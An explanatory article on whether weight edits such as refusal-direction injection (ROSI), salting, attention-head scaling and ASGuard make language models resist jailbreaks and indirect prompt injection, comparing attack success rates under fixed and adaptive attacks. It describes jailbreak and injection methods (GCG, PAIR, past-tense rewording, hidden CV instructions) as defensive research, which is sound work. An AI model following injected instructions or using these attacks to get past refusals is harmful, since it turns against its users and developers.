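# Can weight edits make a language model resist prompt injection and jailbreaks, and does the gain survive adaptive attacks?

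## What are jailbreaks, prompt injections and weight edits?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Before release, developers usually train a model further so that it follows instructions but refuses some of them, such as requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

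Many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections sit outside the model, in filters and carefully worded prompts. Some researchers and companies instead try to build resistance into the weights, either by altering chosen weights of a finished model or by training it a little more on examples of attacks. Both kinds of weight-level defence are part of the model, so anyone who runs it also gets the defence.

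### Who attacks, and who is harmed

A developer trains a homework chatbot never to swear. A pupil who wants it to swear asks for a scene from a play in which a sailor loses his temper, and the chatbot writes one with swearing in it. This is a very mild jailbreak, and the pupil is the attacker.

David C gives an example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV against the requirements of a job, but the candidate has put hidden text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate is the attacker, and the recruiter, who is the user, gets bad advice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also write that a third party mounts the attack and the user often suffers from it, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by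 the US standards agency NIST.

Usage varies more than these two examples suggest. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so neither category contains the other. For instance, getting a translation tool to write computer code breaks the application's rules but doesn't involve anything the model learned to refuse. They and NIST also recognise "direct" injection, in which the user overrides the instructions of the application's developer. Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind, which a third party carries out.

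Refusal training helps against jailbreaks but may not help against injections, because it teaches a model to react to the content of a request, and the content of an injected request is often harmless. For example, an injection might tell an email assistant to forward the latest sales figures to some address, which the assistant's owner could also legitimately request. The problem is where the request came from. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the difference using a set of permitted objectives. A jailbreak is a request for something outside the set, while a direct injection is a request for something inside it that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. An agent that resists every jailbreak may therefore still fall for a direct injection. The same reasoning applies to instructions planted in an email.

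Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *Prompt injection* that, because the two attacks differ, a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a manipulative plea for a dangerous recipe but miss an injected request for sales figures. A defence against injection can likewise fail to stop jailbreaks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) presents an injection defence trained into a model's weights and states that this defence cannot prevent jailbreaks, because it assumes the user is honest.

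Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different responses. The model should refuse a jailbreak, but it should treat an injected instruction as ordinary text and continue the user's task. If it stopped whenever a document contained something suspicious, attackers could easily keep it from working.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap somewhat. An injected instruction can ask for harmful content, in which case a habit of refusing helps. Willison also notes that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection. But a defence's success against one attack is only weak evidence that it will work against the other.

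Language models have difficulty telling instructions from data because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of the email as one run of tokens, and predict what comes next. Database software, by contrast, can mark a piece of text as data and never execute it. David C argues that injection may never be fully preventable because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He sees detecting injections, training models to put instructions ahead of data and marking the data for them as attempts to add one. He recommends concentrating on conventional safeguards, outside the model, that limit what the whole system can do.

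### What there is to edit

Most language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

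A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how relevant each earlier token is and copies information from the relevant ones. Neurons work on one token at a time. Roughly, a neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds them up and, if the total is high enough, adds its own pattern to the token's list of numbers. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and more than 450,000 neurons. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run them and change them.

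Only attention moves information between tokens, so an instruction hidden in an email can affect the reply only through attention heads that carry information forward from it. That makes heads a natural place to look for a defence against injection. For refusal, researchers have found another possible target, a direction in the activations that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers.

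Before editing the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, researchers have to find it, for example by switching off attention heads one at a time and seeing what changes. A part that matters for refusing may also matter for other things.

### Ways of changing a finished model

A targeted edit is a direct change to chosen weights, meant to alter one behaviour without affecting others. Someone identifies a few attention heads, some neurons or a direction, decides how the relevant weights should change, and writes in the new values. A block of weights W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW is zero nearly everywhere or has some other very restricted form.

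Security fine-tuning is further training on examples of attacks paired with correct responses. The training procedure measures how far the model's output is from the correct response, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. This also produces a ΔW, but the person fine-tuning chooses the examples and the procedure determines which weights change, whereas someone making a targeted edit chooses the location directly. The two methods can overlap, since one can restrict fine-tuning to a few layers or use an optimiser to work out how large a targeted edit should be.

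In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, for example, Bradshaw and Capitella fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 samples built from emails and articles, some clean and some with planted instructions. Each sample included a question and an answer that ignored anything planted. Training took about half an hour. They then ran a separate set of attacks that tried to get particular words into the model's output. Of these attacks, 36% succeeded against the original model and none succeeded against the fine-tuned model.

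That is a large change for half an hour's work. The researchers expect the model to remain vulnerable to attacks unlike those in the training data, and they did not check whether it had become worse at anything else. The defence also depends partly on the application, which must strip from incoming text the markers that show the model where data begins and ends.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour, in the hope that a jailbreak cannot then extract it. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data, which suggests that some methods hide knowledge more than they remove it.

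Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. As the model runs, the operator adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at some layer, which makes the model more likely to refuse, for example, or to write in a more formal style. The effect lasts only while the operator keeps adding the numbers. The operator can often make the same change permanent by building it into the weights, which makes it a targeted edit.

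Finally, some defences leave the model itself unchanged. Filters check its inputs and outputs. The prompt can tell the model to treat certain text with suspicion, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that, in a test with one otherwise undefended model, a reminder of the user's task cut the success rate of basic injections from 46% to 10%. A stronger form of injection still succeeded 59% of the time. Anyone testing a weight-level defence needs to know whether the prompt included such a reminder, because its effect could otherwise be attributed to the edit.

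### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (number of attempts judged successful) ÷ (number of attempts)

A judge is a rule, a person or another model that scores each response 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the ASR is the average of these scores. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ways automated judges go wrong. Many count any response other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack that works on the model can also make the judge give the wrong score. And a defence that works much like the judge will score well no matter how many attacks get past both.

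Reports of a lower ASR may give the absolute reduction, which is the old rate minus the new one in percentage points, or the relative reduction, which divides that difference by the old rate. Here are three invented models, each attacked 200 times before an edit and 200 times after:

| Model | Successes before | Successes after | ASR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
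| A | 80 | 20 | 40% → 10% | 30 points | 75% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4% → 1% | 3 points | 75% |
| C | 80 | 74 | 40% → 37% | 3 points | 7.5% |

The edits to A and B both cut successful attacks by 75%, but the edit to A stopped sixty attacks in 200 and the edit to B stopped only six. The attack success rate fell by the same three percentage points for B and C, which eliminated most of the successful attacks on B but only a small share of those on C. To judge an edit, readers need the success rates before and after it, and the number of attempts behind each rate.

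An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per try or per attacker, since an attacker may try many times. Suppose each try against an edited model succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rate per try was 5% before the edit, the same attacker would have got through more than 99% of the time. The edit therefore reduces the success rate by 80% per try, but by only a little over a third for an attacker who tries 100 times. Real attempts are not independent, but the two rates still measure different things.

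Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test validly measures the one it is meant to. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. Similar mismatches turn up regularly in tests of language models. Changing the layout of a test can be enough to change the ASR. In the main set-up of *Heads of Security*, an undefended Llama model had an ASR of 16% against basic injections. The 46% mentioned above came from a different arrangement of the same benchmark.

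A low ASR is easy to achieve if nothing else is measured, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Tests of a defence therefore also need to measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and performance on ordinary work.

### What the attacker can see and do

An attacker with query access can send inputs and read the replies, as any chatbot customer can. Some services also return the probability of each token, which the attacker can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close. Prompt injection does not require query access, but the attacker must control something that the victim's system will read.

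An attacker who has a copy of the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack from 2023, uses gradients to search for text that gets past a model's refusals. The search takes many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 500 steps of 512 queries each for one short string. Strings found on an open-weight model sometimes also work on closed models.

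An attacker with full control of the weights can try to train the defence away or edit it out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this control, and some companies sell a limited form of it by letting customers fine-tune their models.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters separately from the attacker's access. A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks that someone wrote before testing the defence and does not change in response to it. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, gives the standard description, in which the attacker starts once the defence is completely specified, uses anything that can be known about it, and is bound only by the test's limits on access. Security researchers routinely assume a knowledgeable attacker because designs leak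 and many are public anyway.

Any weight-level defence should be tested separately for whether the edit lowers the measured attack success rate and whether that rate stays low against an attacker who knows of the edit. A fixed suite of attacks can test only the first, and its results can mislead badly about the second. Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. The fine-tuned Llama model that resisted all of its developers' test attacks has met that necessary condition, but only for one kind of attack on emails and articles.

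## Does strengthening refusal in the weights stop jailbreaks?

One way to edit a model against jailbreaks is to find what changes inside it when it refuses and strengthen that change. In many open-weight chat models, a single direction in the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses.

### Measuring a refusal direction

A researcher collects two sets of prompts, such as requests for bomb recipes and requests for cake recipes. The model processes all of them, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to start its reply. Each prompt yields one list of numbers. The average of the lists for the harmful prompts is μ, the average for the harmless ones is ν, and the refusal direction is their difference:

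s = μ − ν

The researcher then rescales s to length 1 and writes it ŝ.

Suppose the lists held only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives ŝ = (0.8, 0.6). We measure how far a new prompt lies along this direction by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in ŝ and adding the results. The average harmful prompt scores 5.2, the average harmless one 0.2, and a prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2.2. The arithmetic is the same for real lists, which have thousands of numbers.

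A difference between averages doesn't prove that this direction causes the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested that in 2024. Erasing the direction from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The two defences below build on their work.

The direction may still reflect the prompts' subject as well as refusal, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject too. A model that has lost its safety training answers both kinds, so the difference between its averages for them may reflect only the subject.

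### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, build the refusal direction into a model's weights. They work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and call their method Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. It involves no training. They measure ŝ from 50 pairs of prompts, pick the layer where it works best on a separate set, and then change every matrix whose output the model adds to a token's list of numbers. In each layer these include the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the block of neurons. The new weights are

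W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where α sets the strength of the edit and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. "Rank-one" means that every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list, here ŝ. The edit can alter almost every number in W, but only in this very restricted way.

If h is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, the output becomes

W′h = Wh + α (w̄·h) ŝ

The edited matrix adds its original output plus some amount of the refusal direction. Since w̄ is the average row, w̄·h is the average of the numbers in the original output Wh. The researchers intend this as a small, consistent push towards refusal on a typical input. Nothing in the formula makes the push larger for a harmful request than for a harmless one. The model probably starts refusing harmful requests first because they already lie further along ŝ. If so, it would next start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful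 ones.

The team tested nine models with ordinary safety training, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They used 550 instructions in 11 categories to test plain harmful requests, and a second model judged the replies. They took jailbreaks from four existing collections, including WildJailbreak, which imitates tactics from real users' conversations, and a set of role-play prompts that users had shared online. They also checked whether the models still answered 512 everyday instructions. The table gives percentages before and after the edit.

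| Model | Refuses plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attack success rate | Answers everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 42.3 → 8.2 | 99.4 → 99.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 3.5 → 0.1 | 98.8 → 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 99.2 → 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.4 |
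| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 | 99.6 → 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 81.2 → 43.9 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 99.6 → 97.7 |

The edit lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak for every model, often by a lot. That is a good result for an edit that needs only a hundred prompts and no training. But on the four Qwen models and Yi, more than a third of the attacks still worked. If each attempt had an independent 36.7% chance of success, someone who tried three prompts would have about a 75% chance of getting through at least once.

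A model's refusal rate on plain requests is also a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. The unedited Qwen2.5 3B refused 99.5% of plain harmful requests, yet 93.7% of WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it. On another collection, which contains both plain and disguised requests, the edit cut the same model's attack success rate from 8.3% to 1.2% for plain requests, but only from 37.4% to 26.7% for disguised ones.

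The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, changed by at most 0.6 points on any of the nine models. The largest loss was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 67.6% to 63.2%. That model, the smallest of the nine, also refused noticeably more everyday instructions than before.

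Abu Shairah and colleagues then tried ROSI on four Dolphin models, whose makers had trained them to ignore safety rules. Because these models show little refusal, the team measured the direction ŝ under a prompt telling them to reject harmful requests, then edited the weights and removed the prompt. The edit raised safe responses from 65.8% to 100% in the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, but the role-play jailbreaks still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. When the team measured the direction without the prompt, the edit made two of the other models clearly less safe. Safe responses from the one built on Qwen2.5 3B fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. A direction measured from harmful and harmless prompts is not always a refusal direction, so anyone who uses one has to check that it is.

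### Sophos's salting

ROSI pushes a model further along its existing refusal direction. The security company Sophos instead moves the direction, so that attacks developed on one copy of a model fail on another. Sophos presented the method at a conference in 2025, and Vörös describes it in *Locking it down*. Many companies build products on the same few open-weight models, so an attacker can develop a jailbreak once and use it against all of them. Vörös compares such a jailbreak to the precomputed tables that attackers use to crack passwords. Websites defeat these tables by mixing a different random value, called a salt, into each password before scrambling it.

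Salting fine-tunes a language model so that it still refuses harmful requests, but with different activations. Vörös first measures the refusal direction as above, then trains the model to minimise the sum of two penalties. The first is the usual penalty for departing from the correct response, which keeps the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The second grows when the activations on a harmful prompt line up with the old refusal direction, and it applies only at layers 16 to 20, where the alignment is strongest.

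Vörös tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. For each model, he took 300 jailbreaks produced by GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, all of which worked on the unmodified version. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama and 1.35% on Vicuna, or roughly eight and four prompts. MMLU scores barely changed.

The starting rate is 100% because Vörös chose only prompts that had succeeded. Text that GCG finds is often finely tuned to the exact model it was searched on, so almost any change to the model will break some of it. In his controls, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the second penalty, lowered the rate to around 40–60%, as did changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Salting lowers the rate much further than either, so the second penalty clearly contributes something, but the fair comparison for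 salting is with those controls rather than with 100%.

Replaying old prompts tests whether attackers' existing jailbreaks for the public model also work on the salted one. The prompts in this set hardly worked at all. This resistance would help a company that salts a public model and keeps the new weights private.

This test can't show that new attacks would fail, because GCG found the 300 prompts by searching against the original weights, and nobody in the test repeated the search against the salted ones. Vörös examined the activations and found that GCG's text shifts a harmful prompt towards the region of harmless prompts in the original model, but not in the salted one. He suggests that salting has in effect inverted the refusal direction, so the old text now pushes the model towards refusing. A new search against the salted weights might find text that pushes the other way.

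The password analogy is also imperfect, because each password gets its own random salt, whereas the method as Vörös describes it steers every copy of a model away from the same measured direction. Two companies that salted the same model might end up with similar results. If so, a jailbreak developed on one would also work on the other, which is the problem salting was meant to solve. Vörös reports no test of this.

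### Why a weight edit can amount to steering

In ROSI's formula, W′h is the old output plus some amount of ŝ, so a weight edit can have the same effect as activation steering. A November 2026 dispute about mathematics, not security, made this link unusually clear.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, their MIT post, reports that Astra changed about 0.016% of Qwen's weights and that Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers described this as "natively editing" the weights and predicted that language models would soon take over optimising other networks.

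Qwen's main trouble was that it got stuck. It repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of room, which happened on 93% of the problems. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra fixed this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a useful piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. That gave a "loop direction" u, by the same recipe that gives a refusal direction. It then chose 64 neurons in each of two layers and changed the weights that determine what they add to a token's list of numbers:

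W′ = W − 6 u uᵀW

Each neuron's contribution along u now points the opposite way and is five times as large. Neurons that used to push the model towards looping now push it away.

Both this edit and ROSI have the form W′ = W + u vᵀ, and for any such edit

W′h = Wh + (v·h) u

The second term is a push along the fixed direction u, and its strength, v·h, depends on the current activations. In ROSI, u is the refusal direction and v is α times the average row of W. In Astra's edit, v comes from how much each chosen neuron already wrote along the loop direction, so the push is stronger where the model is looping.

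In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at UC San Diego showed that Astra's edit is a special case of steering with a context-dependent strength. They concluded that Astra had behaved like a clever researcher applying known techniques, and they improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) had already, in April, combined a fixed direction with a varying strength. Honnibal (2026) also pointed out, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, that Astra had worked on Qwen by writing Python programs, although the post's summary gave the impression that it had just looked at the raw numbers.

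The disagreement is about how new the method is and doesn't cast doubt on the score, which others have reproduced. The San Diego team's account of what the edit does to the activations is algebraically correct.

Edits that look different can also turn out to be steering. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used ordinary gradient training to fix the same looping, and found that the training favoured weights attached to activations that hardly vary between inputs. Changing such a weight adds nearly the same list of numbers every time. Adding three fixed lists to the activations, without changing any weights, worked about as well as editing only the favoured weights. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had found something similar in many cases of a common, low-compute kind of fine-tuning. Some security fine-tuning may therefore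 work the same way, though neither study looked at security.

This matters for refusal because the known weaknesses of steering carry over to the edits. Steering can bring out something a model already does, but whether it can add something new is much less clear. Qwen could already do the mathematics. The replication *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) found that every answer the unedited model finished was correct, and Syed got 41.0% from the unedited model just by switching off its long reasoning. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had another AI agent edit a related set of skills in the same model, including reading handwriting. The edits changed how the model wrote its answers but hardly improved what it could read.

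By analogy, an edit along the refusal direction might make a model refuse more firmly when it recognises harm, without helping it recognise harm in disguise. ROSI's weaker results on disguised requests fit that explanation but don't prove it.

The strength of the edit also matters. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. A direction that produces refusal at one strength could do something else at another, so we can't assume that an α that works well on one model will work on another.

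### What the tests leave out

ROSI's main experiments lack a random-direction control like the one Astra ran in the dispute over Qwen. When Astra used a random direction in place of u, the score on practice problems rose only from about 9% to 12.5%, compared with 33% for the loop direction in its plainest form. The equivalent for ROSI would be to push a model equally hard in a random direction and run the same jailbreaks. Some might fail merely because the model had changed, as many prompts did in Sophos's controls. The control is also worth running because Syed found that training about 140,000 randomly chosen weights stopped Qwen's loops as well as training the same number of carefully chosen ones. The effect of an edit can therefore depend little on which weights it changes, even when it changes only a tiny share of them.

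Over-refusal is also poorly tested. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured it on everyday instructions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as which cleaning products one should never mix. A general push towards refusal would probably affect those questions first, so a model could pass the everyday test and still be useless to a nurse or a pharmacist. Vörös reports only MMLU, which doesn't measure refusal. The software he used normally scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model can score well and still refuse many requests in conversation.

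Both groups also tested their edited models with attacks that others had prepared in advance. Vörös leaves other kinds of automated attack, and larger models, to future work. The missing experiment is to rerun the attacker's search on the edited model, with the same number of steps as on the original, and report how often it succeeds and how long it takes. If the search succeeded just as often but took ten times as long, the edit would still be somewhat useful to a company that keeps its weights secret. It would be less useful for an open-weight model, where an attacker can search for as long as they like and someone with the weights may be able to remove refusal altogether.

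## Does editing a few attention heads or neurons stop jailbreaks?

ROSI pushes a model towards refusal at every layer. A more selective edit changes only the attention heads, neurons or individual weights that matter most for a behaviour. It aims to make the model resist harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often, but it requires finding the right parts first.

### Strengthening the parts that detect harm and refuse

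In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tested a method they call Circuit-Based Safety Editing on six open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion weights each.

They first look for attention heads that respond to harm, using 51 pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. In one pair, the prompts ask how to make a bomb and how to make a model out of everyday items. For each head, they measure how strongly it attends to the word "bomb" when the model reaches the end of the prompt, and subtract how strongly it attends to the harmless word in the same position. They average these differences over all the pairs and select the 3% of heads with the highest averages, which is about 31 of 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B.

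Chu and colleagues next look for heads that help produce a refusal. The model replies to both prompts in a pair, usually refusing one and answering the other. The difference between its average activations during the two replies gives a refusal direction for each layer. ROSI's direction is similar but comes from the moment before the reply starts. Chu and colleagues then measure how far each head's addition to a token's list of numbers lies along the refusal direction. They keep the top 3% of heads, and the top 1% of neurons by the same measure.

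The edit multiplies the weights that determine what each chosen part adds:

W′ = αW

Here α is 2 for heads and 1.5 for neurons, and the edit requires no training. A head that adds little on a harmless prompt still adds little when its output is doubled, which should make the edit more selective than ROSI.

Deleting the highest-scoring 1% of the chosen parts cut Llama 3 8B's rate of safe responses under GCG from 75% to 2%, which shows that these parts matter. In another experiment, the researchers ran a harmful prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output on a matching harmless prompt. In five of the six models, this narrowed the gap in the refusal heads' activity between harmful and harmless prompts by 20% to 35%. In Llama 3 8B it narrowed the gap by less than 1%, so the explanation that detection heads drive refusal heads fits that model poorly, even though the edit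 worked best there.

Chu and colleagues also did the experiment missing from the tests of ROSI and salting. They ran GCG for 1,000 steps on each harmful request, against the original model and then from scratch against the edited one. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, converted from their safety rates. The middle column comes from a separate run that used attack text GCG had found on the original model.

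| Model | Original | Edited, old attack text | Edited, new attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47 | 5 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 13 | 38 |
| Guanaco 7B | 90 | 55 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 11 | 30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47 | 0 | 11 or 17 |

The edit cut the average attack success rate from 57% to 14% when the old attack text was replayed, but only to 30% when GCG could search against the edited weights. A test that only replayed old attacks would therefore suggest that the edit stops about three quarters of attacks, when it stops a little under half of new ones. For Guanaco, most of the apparent benefit disappeared under the new attacks. The paper gives two figures for the edited Qwen3, and the 30% average uses the higher one because it is consistent with the paper's reported average.

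The remaining benefit is probably real. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, gave broadly similar figures. A person also labelled 100 responses without knowing which model wrote them, and rated 68% of the original models' responses safe, compared with 94% of the edited models'. Llama Guard's figures for the same responses were 63% and 78%, so it may understate the improvement.

This is much better evidence than a fixed attack suite, but it covers one type of attack at one level of effort. GCG succeeded on only 23% of requests against the original Llama 3 8B, so it wasn't a strong attack on that model even before the edit. The researchers also ran standard GCG, without adapting its search to the edited heads.

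Results with other attacks show that how well the edit seems to work depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites a request in ordinary language and keeps revising it after failures. AutoDAN-HGA creates readable prompts by combining and altering earlier ones. Against the edited Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded 7% of the time and the new GCG attacks 30%. The edit reduced PAIR's success rate only from 96% to 80%.

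Strengthening more parts, or strengthening them further, can also lower the safety rate. Against ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attack text, doubling both sets of heads raised Llama 3 8B's safety rate from 14% to 89%, but strengthening the neurons as well lowered it to 27%. Multiplying the heads by four instead of two reduced the same model's safety rate under GCG from 99% to 8%. Anyone using this method therefore has to tune it for each model, and a setting that works well against one attack may work badly against another.

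The edit has moderate drawbacks. MMLU scores fell by about three or four points on five of the models and hardly changed on Guanaco. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 79.2% to 71.6%. The researchers also tested 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusals fell from 69.4% to 64.2% on Llama 2 but rose on the other five models. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, though the researchers call these changes marginal.

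### Training around the heads that a jailbreak uses

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that help a particular jailbreak succeed. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) mainly targets a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, so that it looks like a question about history. This jailbreak is a good test of a narrow repair because a model may refuse a request phrased in the present tense but answer the same request phrased in the past tense.

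They took 100 harmful requests and made 20 past-tense versions of each. From these they picked one group where the model refused the present-tense version but answered the past-tense one, and another where it refused both. For each group they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between parts of the model contributed to the reply, and kept the strongest connections. They then looked for heads that appeared among these connections only when the jailbreak succeeded, and found 11 out of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. At least some of these heads respond to tense. A simple classifier using the activations of one of them could tell past from present 77% of the time.

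Switching the 11 heads off reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 42% to 29%. The researchers then gave each number in a head's output its own multiplier and trained only the multipliers until the model tended to refuse the past-tense requests. This reduced the success rate to 13%. The multipliers can be built into the weights, which would make this a targeted edit. But the edit lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.2% to 64.3%, and the equivalent edit lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 72.2% to 50.3%.

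ASGuard therefore has a last stage, in which Park and colleagues fine-tune the model's own weights on examples of refusals with the multipliers held in place, then remove the multipliers. They want the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the suspect heads. The finished model is a product of security fine-tuning, and the targeted edit is a temporary aid during training, although Park and colleagues describe ASGuard as a surgical repair.

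In the headline results, for Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 42% to 8% for the past-tense jailbreak, from 15% to 1% for GCG, and from 30% to 13% for LogiBreak, which translates requests into formal logic. These figures come from three separately trained models, each built around heads chosen for that attack (four for GCG and two for LogiBreak).

The model trained only against past-tense requests did almost as well on the other two attacks, with success rates of 1% for GCG and 15% for LogiBreak. This is encouraging because both attacks were new to this model, whereas its training and main test used past-tense versions of requests from the same collection of 100. But it also suggests that much of the gain comes from a general shift towards refusing. Park and colleagues don't report running a new GCG search against the finished model, so the 1% may be closer to the results for old attack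 text in the table above than to those for new attack text.

Further comparisons support a general shift. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. Its last column covers harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, which were chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

| Version | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 28.9 |
| Suspect heads switched off | 29 | 34.7 |
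| Multipliers only | 13 | 66.2 |
| Full ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 |
| Full ASGuard on 10 random heads | 5 | 89.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% refusal examples | 21 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% refusal examples | 3 | 80.3 |

The version built around random heads resisted the jailbreak slightly better than ASGuard itself, so choosing the heads carefully wasn't necessary for a low attack success rate. Careful selection did help by doing less damage to the model's handling of harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

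Even though it edits the right heads, ASGuard more than doubled the share of these harmless requests that Llama refused, and on Qwen2.5 7B it raised the share from 12.9% to 70.5%. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the model would refuse far fewer everyday ones. Still, if a developer adopted ASGuard to fix one jailbreak, users might notice the refusals first. The problem doesn't show up in the MMLU score, which was 68.2% before and after.

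### Removing weights that help write harmful answers

The defences so far try to make a model refuse more reliably, so an attack that gets past refusal defeats them. An alternative is to weaken the model's ability to write harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that setting 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero greatly reduced its harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

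They started with harmful requests and the answers that a jailbroken copy of the model gave. Let L measure how unlikely the model finds such an answer. For each weight W they calculated

I = W × (∂L/∂W)

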